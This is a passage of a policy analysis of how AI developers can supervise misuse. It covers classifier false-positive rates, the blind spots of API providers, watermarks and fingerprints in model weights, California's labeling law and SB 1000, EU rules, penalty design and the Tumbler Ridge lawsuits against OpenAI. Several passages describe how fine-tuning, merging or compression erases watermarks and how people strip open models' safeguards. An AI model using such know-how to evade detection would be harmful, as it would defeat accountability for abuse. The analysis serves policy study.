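Serious misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a chatbot handles 10 million conversations in a month and one in 100,000 is harmful. A very good classifier might catch 95 percent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It would then flag 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

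| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,100 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If the provider automatically closed every flagged account, it would close accounts over about 105 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Having people review the flags at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, a month's work for five people. A service with a thousand times as many conversations would need 5,000 reviewers.

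The same classifier's flags are much more reliable for a common kind of misuse. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the classifier would raise about 9,500 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so nearly half would be correct.

A provider can reduce the work with a second check. Suppose another program reviews only the flagged conversations, keeps the flag on 90 percent of the harmful ones and removes it from 99 percent of the rest. About 186 flags would remain, nearly half of them correct, but the two programs together would miss about 14 of the 100 harmful conversations. In practice, the second program would probably do worse, because two classifiers are likely to mislabel the same conversations.

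Looking at accounts instead of single conversations also helps a developer identify misuse, because a novelist might trigger the classifier once with a violent scene, while someone running a nude-picture service sends the same kind of request all day.

Under a duty to supervise, the number of unanswered flags would therefore be a poor measure of carelessness. A provider that ignored 10,000 flags might have ignored only 95 real problems. It could reasonably look first at the accounts with the most flags. The woman's letter was much stronger evidence than a typical flag because it identified a particular service and anyone could check the pictures.

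### What an API provider misses

A provider often can't see the product its model is part of. Zhou and colleagues explain that the provider runs the model and the gateway that receives requests, while the customer's software puts each request together from the user's words, the customer's hidden instructions and any documents it adds. Heron's developer would receive a finished request from the card company, but it wouldn't see the company's website or advertising, or learn what happened to the picture afterwards.

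The card company's users share its account, so while the developer can block a forbidden request, only the card company can ban the person who sent it. The developer could require the card company to attach a unique code to each user's requests, which would let the developer spot repeated attempts by the same person without learning the person's name.

Some customers run a provider's model in an environment that they control or audit themselves. Zhou and colleagues say this is common in finance, health care and government. The provider then sees only what the customer agrees to show it.

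Other business customers send requests to the provider's servers under an agreement that it won't keep the data. The provider can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but if a complaint comes a month later, it has no old requests to check. A hospital has good reason to want such an agreement, because data the provider doesn't keep can't leak from its servers. A law requiring every provider to keep records for investigators would take this protection away from the hospital to catch misuse by others.

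Access can also pass through resellers, which buy it from a provider and sell it on. Zhou and colleagues point out that a reseller's customers can't verify which model they are getting without some additional mechanism. The provider may also know the reseller but not the people who send the requests. It can close the reseller's account, but this would cut off everyone who buys through it, including people who have done nothing wrong.

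Stolen access is even harder to deal with. A customer's software identifies itself to an API with a key, which works like a password. Anthropic describes criminals who stole companies' AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. Checking the account holder's identity would have led investigators to the company whose key was stolen. A provider has a better chance of detecting stolen access by noticing a sudden change in how the account is used.

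Finally, people who misuse AI may divide their work among several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says they may use different models at different points in an operation, along with websites and social media accounts. One provider might see only a request to translate a friendly comment, while another sees the plan to post it from 500 fake accounts. Neither could judge the translation request correctly unless the two providers shared what they knew.

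### What a watermark on outputs can show

The developer of a downloaded model doesn't receive users' requests, so it has to start with a suspicious text or picture it comes across and work out whether its model produced it. A watermark in the model's outputs can help, and researchers have made watermarks for both text and images.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In one common method, a secret rule marks some of the model's vocabulary before each new token, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to pick a marked one. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows the rule can count the marked tokens and compare the count with what chance would produce:

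z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of marked ones, and γ is the share expected to be marked by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of marked tokens over the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies by chance.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, 90 of them marked, and γ is 0.25. Chance would produce about 50 marked tokens, so this text has about 40 extra. The standard deviation is about 6.1, so z is about 6.5. If the tokens are independent, an unmarked text would score this high less than once in a billion times.

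Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 9 of 20 tokens are marked, the share is the same, but z is only about 2.1. A weaker watermark also lowers z. If 60 of 200 tokens are marked, z is about 1.6, and roughly one unwatermarked text in 20 would score at least that high by chance.

A provider that hosts its model can apply the secret watermarking rule whenever the model generates text, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run them with software that leaves the rule out. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the preference for marked tokens into the weights themselves, so that the model produces watermarked text even when run with ordinary software.

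Earlier researchers did this by training a model to imitate watermarked text. The model learned the rule only partly, but the detector still tested for the original rule. Xue and colleagues adjust the model and the rule together, so the detector tests for a pattern the model has learned. They also train the watermark to withstand the kinds of changes most likely to erase it. Their detector uses a score learned in training instead of the simple count above.

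The detector recognizes 92 percent of the unmodified model's texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of other texts. It does worse when somebody modifies the model, even though Xue and colleagues then allow it to wrongly flag 5 percent of other texts.

| Change to the model | Share of its texts detected | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 300 steps of fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 1,500 steps of fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.23 |
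| Merging half and half with another model | 0.57 | 0.34 |

The new method clearly beats the older ones, but after 1,500 steps (each a small update to the weights), it misses nearly two thirds of the model's texts.

The false alarms are also a bigger problem than they seem. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 suspicious posts, of which 100 came from a derivative with 1,500 steps of fine-tuning. The detector would correctly flag 37 of those 100 and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900. More than half of the flagged posts would be false alarms, so the developer shouldn't accuse anyone based on one flagged post.

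Someone who trains a model on cookery books could weaken its watermark by accident. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning, merging, or compressing a model to run on a smaller computer, can make current watermarks undetectable. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can also remove watermarks deliberately or forge them. A forger could make harassment appear to come from a model that did not produce it.

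### What a fingerprint in the model can show

A developer that finds a model or product and wants to know whether it derives from the developer's own model can look for a fingerprint, a trait that survives in copies and derivatives. The fingerprint might be a natural feature of the weights or something the developer planted in them before release.

One kind of planted fingerprint is a secret question that gets a secret answer. Without help from the app's owner, the developer of a chatbot could type a meaningless phrase into a suspicious app and see whether the expected reply came back. But *SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that later fine-tuning can gradually overwrite the answer.

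Song and colleagues try to solve this by teaching a model a complete private vocabulary alongside its ordinary one. Fine-tuning on ordinary text tends to preserve both. In one test, they fine-tuned a marked model to judge whether film reviews were positive, and it still gave the secret response every time. But to run the check, the developer has to feed numbers directly into the model instead of typing words, which an app's public website wouldn't normally allow.

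Several people may have worked on a model in turn, and more than one may want to prove their part in it. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) lets each contributor add a separate mark to the weights and check for it later with a private key. The marks don't record who came first. If Heron's developer and the person who made the watercolor version had both used this method, an investigator might be able to tell whether the app builder started from that version or from the original. But the investigator would need the app builder's full weights, and would probably have to seize his computer to get them.

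Researchers can also compare the weights of two unmarked models. Testing one pair takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a whole site like Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive each day. Models made by merging several others are especially hard to trace.

Even a perfect watermark or fingerprint would identify only the model, not who used it or why. A match on one of the woman's pictures would prove that it came from Heron, but thousands of people have Heron. The match also wouldn't show whether she had agreed to the picture. In the San Francisco case, the victims had difficulty finding out which website had made a picture, and several websites could be running the same model.

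A developer could go a little further by putting a different mark in each copy it gives out. If a marked copy turned up on the app builder's server, the developer would know who had originally downloaded it. That person might be the app builder, or might have shared the file with hundreds of strangers. The method also wouldn't work if people could download the model anonymously.

A developer can learn much less from watermarks and fingerprints than OpenAI learned from the Russian operators' messages to their bosses. Watermarks and fingerprints can support an investigation that already has a suspect, but a developer can't use them to monitor users.

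### What remains possible for published weights

Tse and colleagues suggest several indirect sources of information about how people use a downloaded model. A developer with a duty to supervise the use of published weights would have to rely mostly on these sources.

One source of information is the modified versions of a model that people share openly. Many users lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards, but one skilled person can do it and upload the result for others. Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. Often the uploader wants others to find the model and says plainly what it is for. Heron's developer could search weekly for models that carry Heron's name or list it as their origin, and read the descriptions. This search would miss private models and those with misleading labels.

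The developer can report what it finds and ask the host to remove it. Tse and colleagues also see hosts, and companies that run models for others, as the natural place for identity checks and monitoring after release. But hosts have the same problem of scale. Casper and colleagues say that sites like Hugging Face can struggle to reliably identify and remove models that break their rules.

People who have been harmed can supply information that no search would find. The woman knew that the pictures were of her and that she hadn't consented, but she might not know which model made them, and so which company to write to. A watermark would help if Heron's developer offered to test any picture that a victim sent in, because she could then find out whether she had the right company. Tse and colleagues also recommend that the industry share warnings and coordinate its response to incidents, so that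 a report to one company can reach others that need it.

A developer can also learn how people may be misusing downloaded copies of its model by monitoring a comparable model behind an API. If Heron's developer saw a sudden rise in API requests that use a particular trick to undress people in photographs, it could block the trick on its own servers and assume that people with downloaded copies are trying it too. It could then warn the card company and publish an improved filter. A small developer with no API could learn about the trick from larger developers' public reports.

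The developer shouldn't assume that misuse is equally common among people who use its hosted model and people who run a downloaded copy. People who know that a company may read their requests behave more carefully, and the worst offenders may have chosen the downloaded copy for that reason. Tse and colleagues say only that such signals can reveal classes of misuse. A developer can learn from them what kind of harm to expect, but not which user to stop.

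A modest duty for developers who publish weights could therefore include searching regularly for public derivatives, keeping a working address for complaints, sending prompt requests to hosts and issuing public warnings. This would help against versions of Heron that people shared, but would barely help against one that the app builder had made privately. The duty could also leave a developer worse off in court if the developer found a problem and failed to act.

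### Watching before the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see most uses of the model, so it may learn more by delaying publication. In a staged release like the one Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, the developer can look for unexpected uses at each stage and change its plans before publishing the weights.

If Heron's developer had kept the model behind its API for the first three months, it would probably have seen people trying to undress photographs of classmates and colleagues. It could then have removed more nude images from the training data and retrained the model before publishing it, or decided to keep it behind the API. Casper and colleagues caution that training data matters more for some abilities than for others, and that people can often undo safeguards, so retraining wouldn't have guaranteed that the published version was safe.

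Staged release appears to have been uncommon until recently, at least as a documented safety measure. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for 16 well-known open-weight models and model families. Ten were the most downloaded language models released in 2025 by different organizations, and the rest made images or videos. None of the reports mentioned staged release, or any method of tracing the model after release, as a safety measure. The list included a FLUX model from Black Forest Labs and Z.AI's earlier GLM-4.5. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have taken such steps without writing about them.

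Some technical methods also let people run part of a model while the developer keeps some control. In a split release, the user's computer does some of the work and the developer's server does the rest, so the model stops working if the developer disconnects it. The constant exchange of data slows the model down, and a skilled attacker might reconstruct the missing part. Another method locks a model to approved hardware, which many users don't have. A third encrypts the model so that people need the developer's help to run it, but current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, while leading models have many billions. Casper and colleagues treat all three as possible intermediate stages, since a model that users can't run independently isn't really open-weight.

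A trial period also can't show the developer how people would retrain private copies of Heron, as the app builder later did, because nobody has a copy while the model is available only through an API. The developer could offer fine-tuning on its own servers during the trial and watch what people try to make. But Casper and colleagues point out that, to get a realistic picture, it would have to let customers use training data that it would normally refuse. It would then be helping to build some of the models it was worried about, although it could study them and switch them off.

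## Laws in force and how a penalty would change what developers do

California already penalizes developers who do nothing after learning that a released model has been changed to disable the hidden labels that identify pictures, video and audio as made by AI. The rule took effect on August 2, 2026, and the legislature rewrote it within two months.

### California's rule on hidden labels

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the state's Business and Professions Code, applied to "covered providers", meaning anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. If a provider licensed its system to someone else, the contract had to require the licensee to keep the system's labels on AI-generated content working. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled them, it had to revoke the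 license within 96 hours.

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) warned in August that a pending bill, SB 1000, could greatly expand the Act. SB 1000 became law on September 30 and took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) says the law replaces automatic revocation with a process of notice, repair and reporting.

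| | From August 2, 2026 | Since September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Producers of systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users | Producers of any generative AI system publicly accessible in California |
| When licensing the system | Require the licensee by contract to keep the labels working | Notify the licensee of its duties under the Act |
| What starts the clock | Knowing that a licensee disabled the labels | Knowing that an identifiable licensee made the system break the Act |
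| What the provider must do | Revoke the license within 96 hours | End the licensee's permission or send a notice within 72 hours |
| Duty to monitor licensees | None mentioned | Expressly none |

The label must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be extremely hard to remove. The labeling duty covers images, video and audio, so Heron has labels to protect, unlike a model that only writes text.

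If Heron's developer learns that the watercolor version no longer labels its pictures, the developer has three days to end the adapter's permission or send a notice. An adapter who gets a notice has four days to restore the labels or stop using and distributing the model, and to tell the developer which. If the adapter doesn't reply, or admits doing neither, the developer must report this to California's Attorney General. The text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, sets no deadline for that report.

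The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for a covered provider. A developer that first acts ten days after discovering the change is seven days late and owes $35,000. Under the original 96-hour limit, it would have been six days late and owed $30,000. A developer that did nothing for a full year would now owe about $1.8 million. Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the penalty.

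The woman's letter wouldn't trigger the deadline, though, because she complained about nude pictures, not missing labels. The Act lets a licensee make any pictures as long as the labels work.

The amended Act says that providers need not "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire into" what licensees do with a system. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of a June draft of SB 1000, presents this as a clarification. It says the bill reflects feedback from stakeholders, and it lists no opponents.

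Another clause may make licensees harder to identify. It bars a provider from requiring personal information for access to its system beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. Read literally, this would stop Heron's developer from requiring contact details before a download, and perhaps from checking who its API users are. Lawmakers probably didn't intend to stop companies from asking for a payment card, so a court might read the clause more narrowly. But the clause still gives the developer a reason to collect fewer names, and the developer's duty to act depends on knowing about an identifiable licensee.

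### Downloaded copies and the sites that host them

Ending the adapter's permission changes only their legal position, since the downloaded file still works. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright in model weights, even the legal position might not change much.

The amended Act partly avoids this problem because the duty to repair the model or stop using it comes from the statute, so an adapter who receives a notice can't escape it by arguing that the license was invalid. However, someone has to find the adapter first, and the consequences of ignoring a notice are modest. The adapter could owe $5,000 as a "violator", but the clause that makes each day a separate violation doesn't mention licensees. The original Act also let public lawyers seek a court order against a licensee who kept using a model after losing the license, but SB 1000 left that provision out of the new penalty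 section. An adapter who publishes a modified model might count as a covered provider and face the daily penalties, but the text is unclear.

The change from revocation to notice matters most for permissive licenses. Apache 2.0 doesn't require users to keep labels working, and a developer can't revoke it while the user complies with its terms. A company that published Heron under Apache 2.0 could hardly have obeyed the original rule. OpenRAIL-M is also irrevocable and would have caused a similar problem. Now the developer can comply by sending an email, whichever license it chose.

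From January 1, 2027, sites that offer weights for download in California must not knowingly make available a system that doesn't place the labels. SB 1000 did not change this rule. If Heron's developer tells Hugging Face that a particular derivative no longer places the labels, Hugging Face will have a legal reason to remove it.

Two details of the hosting rule are unclear. The clause on daily penalties doesn't mention hosts or licensees, so a court would have to decide whether a violation by a host means one model, one download or something else. If software outside the weights adds the labels, a host that stores only the weights can't easily tell whether the system labels its pictures.

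The Act might still help the woman learn where her pictures came from. Every covered provider must offer a free public tool that checks whether its system made or altered a picture, or direct people to someone else's tool that does. She could upload a picture to Heron's tool and, if the label had survived, confirm that she was writing to the right company. She would learn nothing from the tool if the app builder had removed the label.

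### Which license terms cost a developer the European exemption

European Union law does not impose a general duty on developers to police their model licenses, but the AI Act of 2024 gives them a reason to choose some license terms over others. The Act requires makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the models. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from these two duties. To qualify, a model must have a license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and its maker must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

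The exemption is fairly narrow. Even an exempt developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training material. Models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, don't qualify.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explained which license terms disqualify a model from the AI Act's open-source exemptions. These include terms that allow only research or non-commercial use, ban redistribution, restrict use once a product has a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial license. But the Commission accepts specific safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, though regulators will probably apply them.

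If Heron counts as a general-purpose model, a ban on sexual pictures of real people should therefore not disqualify it from the exemption. The OpenRAIL-M ban on disparaging people would be harder to defend as proportionate. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial license would not qualify because it restricts commercial use, regardless of its terms on harassment. Meta's Llama licenses would not qualify either, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

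So the exemption mostly discourages restrictions that protect a developer's income. It may still discourage some safety terms, because a developer that isn't sure whether its list of forbidden uses is proportionate can remove the doubt by choosing the Apache 2.0 license. The exemption saves only some paperwork, so it is unlikely to determine which license a large company chooses.

### The European directive on defective products

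The EU's new Product Liability Directive is closer to the control view. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. Under Article 11, it can't use this defense if the defect came from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Control includes being able to supply updates, and authorizing or consenting to someone else's modification.

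This affects the API most clearly. If the developer updates Heron and the new version has a dangerous defect, the developer can't argue that the original was safe. The developer can also be liable for never fixing a defect it discovers, even though the directive's introduction says the directive doesn't itself require anyone to supply updates.

It is less clear how the law applies to the published weights. Heron's developer can supply an update in the sense that it can post a repaired version. But the introduction says a maker shouldn't be liable when a product's owner fails to install an update, and the developer can't make anyone replace a downloaded copy. The developer would probably be safer posting the repair than doing nothing.

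If courts treated a general license as consent under the words about authorizing a modification, a developer that allowed every change could have more control, in the legal sense, than one that set limits. Heron's restricted license, for example, arguably never authorized the nude-picture version. Courts may decide instead that consent means approving a particular change. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it also counts as a maker, so the adapter could be liable too.

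The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a watercolor model would normally be exempt. Heron's developer sells API access, so it would have a harder time showing that its free release was unrelated to its business. Asking users for personal data in return can also make a release commercial, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If the card company builds exempt software into a commercial product, someone harmed by a defect can claim against the company.

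The woman would still struggle to win a claim, because the directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognized, and she would have to show that Heron was defective. Showing that someone could retrain it for abuse might not be enough. If she did prove a defect, Article 13 of the directive would stop the developer from paying her less because the app builder had contributed to the harm. The developer would have to recover the app builder's share from the app builder.

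### Three penalties applied to Heron

A legislature that wanted developers to supervise misuse, rather than labels or defects, could choose among the three penalties discussed so far. Suppose again that the app builder sells nude pictures of real people and the developer ignores the woman's letter for a year.

| Penalty | API | Restricted weights | Permissive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture of license rights | Loses contract claims but still controls the servers | Loses the ban it neglected, or the whole license | Loses almost nothing |
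| Loss of the defense that the user was to blame | Serious, since closing the account could have reduced the harm | Serious only if the developer could have done something useful | The same |
| Fine for ignoring known misuse | Applies, since it could have closed the account | Applies if it ignored a useful step, such as writing to a host | The same |

The effect of forfeiture depends on how the developer makes money. Suppose Heron's restricted license brings in $2 million a year from businesses that pay for commercial use. If a court cancels only the ban on harassment, the developer loses a term that earned it nothing. If the court cancels the whole license, the developer could lose the $2 million, so it has a strong reason to respond. It could hire reviewers for, say, $300,000 a year, or it could avoid that expense by deleting the harassment ban from its next license and keeping the ban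 on unpaid commercial use. The harsher form of forfeiture therefore makes deleting the harassment ban more attractive.

Lawmakers could forbid developers to remove bans on harmful uses from their licenses, but they would then be writing the license terms themselves. They might as well outlaw the harmful uses directly, as Stallman and others have suggested.

McDuff and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the licensed models on Hugging Face had no use restrictions. Their developers could ignore every complaint because they would have no restrictions to forfeit. The penalty would fall on developers who had tried to set limits.

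Losing a defense would affect developers in proportion to how much it raised their expected losses from lawsuits. Suppose the woman's claim is worth $200,000. In the API example, she might have a 10 percent chance of winning if the developer could blame the app builder, and a 40 percent chance if it couldn't. Removing the defense would raise the developer's expected cost from $20,000 to $80,000, so it should be willing to spend up to $60,000 more on dealing with complaints like hers. If the app builder already had a private copy when she complained, supervision would probably have changed nothing, so removing the defense might raise her chance only from 2 percent to 4 percent. The developer's expected cost would then rise by $4,000.

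These numbers are invented, but they show that this penalty is strongest where the developer could have prevented the harm. Its weakness is that it depends on victims who can identify the developer and afford to sue, and most of the women in the app builder's pictures may never do either. Lawmakers would also have to choose carefully what makes a developer lose the defense. If the only trigger were failing to enforce its own published rules, a developer could protect itself by publishing fewer rules.

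A fine avoids both problems because the regulator doesn't need a victim who can pay for a lawyer, and the developer can't avoid the fine by switching to the MIT license. But the fine in the table applies only to misuse the developer knows about, and a developer has some control over how much misuse it learns about.

### Developers that changed their licenses

The argument against forfeiture assumes that developers can easily drop their use restrictions. Several large developers have dropped theirs, although none faced a forfeiture rule.

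DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 language model in December 2024 under its own license, which listed forbidden uses. It released R1 under the MIT license a month later, and an updated V3 under the same license in March 2025. Google's early Gemma models came with a policy on prohibited uses, and Google reserved the right to restrict use that broke its terms. It released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in 2026. Meta made a similar change that year with Muse Glimmer.

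Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion models in 2022 under a responsible AI license that allowed commercial use. In 2024 it released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under terms that required many commercial users to pay. That July, after users complained, it introduced a community license that made the model free for businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue. Larger businesses still needed a paid license, and everyone had to follow an acceptable-use policy.

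These cases show that a developer can change its terms from one release to the next, sometimes within weeks, but they don't show why. DeepSeek, Google and Meta may have wanted more users, fewer questions from customers' lawyers or an easier comparison with rivals that already used permissive licenses. Stability AI needed revenue. Nobody was threatening to punish the first three for poor supervision, so their changes aren't evidence that developers drop restrictions to avoid supervision.

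Still, the changes make the prediction about forfeiture more plausible. If companies drop their restrictions even without a legal threat, a penalty that applies only to restrictions would give them another reason to do so. A ban on harassment brings in no money, and Stability AI's case suggests that developers will keep the terms that do.

A new license usually doesn't replace the old one on models that people already have. Gemma 3, for example, is still under the terms Google gave it. A forfeiture law could therefore still affect earlier releases, and a developer would have to offer those models again under new terms to escape it completely. A company that no longer earns anything from them would lose little by doing so.

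Comparing licenses before and after a penalty took effect would provide better evidence. California's original revocation rule can't settle the question because it was in force for only eight weeks and concerned labels.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Suppose 20 public versions of Heron break its rules. Searching for them costs the developer $100,000 a year, and dealing with each one costs $2,000. The law imposes a fine of $35,000 for each violation that the developer knows about and ignores.

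| What the developer does | Cost of searching | Cost of responding | Fines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't search | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Searches and acts | $100,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $140,000 |
| Searches and does nothing | $100,000 | $0 | $700,000 | $800,000 |

The fine gives the developer a strong reason to act on what it finds, but no reason to search. Doubling it to $70,000 would raise the last total to $1.5 million and leave the other two unchanged, so not searching would still be cheapest. This is true for a fine of any size, as long as the developer is fined only for what it knows about.

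Complaints change the calculation because they can give the developer knowledge it didn't look for. If victims report five of the 20 versions, the developer will deal with them, because doing so costs $10,000 and the fines would be $175,000. The developer could try to avoid complaints by not publishing an address, so a law of this kind should require a working address and treat a credible complaint sent there as knowledge.

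The other 15 versions would remain, but lawmakers could reach some of them by also fining developers for violations that a reasonable search would have found. If such a search would turn up ten of the 20, a developer that didn't search would face $350,000 in fines, and the $140,000 search would be worthwhile. But a university that publishes one model may not have $140,000. It would probably stop publishing unless the law required much less of it than of a large company. The law would also have to define a reasonable search of public sites, since no developer can search private computers.

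A legislature could instead encourage developers to look for misuse by protecting them from fines if they search in good faith and respond within a set time. Developers would have less to fear from an honest mistake in their review. Section 324A, the rule on undertakings, currently discourages some developers from searching.

There is little direct evidence that developers, for legal reasons, avoid finding out how their models are used. The closest evidence comes from franchising, where Emerson found that companies have a reason not to step in when customers complain. Monitoring can also benefit developers by protecting paying customers, improving a model's safeguards and showing lawmakers that the company takes misuse seriously. The table leaves out these benefits, which may be worth more than $140,000 to a company that runs a popular API.

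### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a user's conversations with ChatGPT. Its safety team saw her discuss gun violence, but the company decided not to alert the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian. On February 10, 2026, the user, who was then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself.

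OpenAI confirmed after the attack that it had already banned her account in June 2025. It said it had considered going to the police but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. It later disclosed that she had opened a second account.

OpenAI therefore monitored use and enforced its terms, which are two of the things supervision usually means. The dispute is about a third, warning somebody outside the company. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny reports that the province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. A court would have to test the allegation.

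Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting were the first to sue OpenAI. In early September, 30 more people, including survivors, joined them, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's walking away from mediation.

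OpenAI then filed dozens of motions asking a US court to dismiss the victims' and families' cases, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). Its lawyers argued that any legal action belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). That argument is about where the cases should be heard, not whether OpenAI should have called the police.

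The province filed its own lawsuit in San Francisco on September 21. It accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The province wants money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history. Those records could matter a great deal because they would show how specific the threats were in June 2025.

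Forfeiture would be useless here, because OpenAI had used its right to close the account and nobody wants it to lose that right. A fine for ignoring known misuse would depend on what counts as ignoring it. OpenAI could say that it acted by banning her, while the families could say that the ban did nothing to protect the people she might attack. California's labeling law avoids this kind of dispute by specifying what the provider must do, how soon, and when to tell the Attorney General. A law on threats of violence would need similar detail but would be harder to write, because a serious threat is harder to recognize than a missing label.

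Requiring companies to report every flagged conversation would send the police many false alarms. A better threshold would depend on whether a trained reviewer had found a specific target, a plan or access to weapons. Companies could then report fewer cases, and the police would have reason to take each one seriously. Even so, a report eight months before an attack might not have prevented it. The families would have to show what the police would probably have done with the information.

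Other companies could draw two conflicting lessons from the case. The families' strongest fact seems to be that OpenAI knew about the conversations, and it knew only because it was monitoring. A lawyer might therefore advise a company to flag less or keep fewer records. But a company that stopped monitoring could face a claim that it should have known, particularly if its competitors monitored. OpenAI doesn't seem to have stopped. Less than three weeks after the province sued, OpenAI published its findings about the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. But that is only one company, and it may have kept monitoring because so many people were watching it.

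Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. Its full title refers to a new Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details.

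The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what British Columbia wanted. Academics and legal experts warned of loopholes and a long wait before it took effect, according to Al-Bilad's *كندا تسعى لتقييد روبوتات الدردشة بعد حادث إطلاق نار مميت في مدرسة* (2026).

A duty to have a crisis protocol is harder to avoid than a fine that depends on knowledge, because a company must have the protocol whether or not it has noticed a dangerous user. But the duty would only work when a company runs the chatbot. If the shooter had run a downloaded model on her own computer, nobody would have received the conversations that OpenAI's staff flagged.
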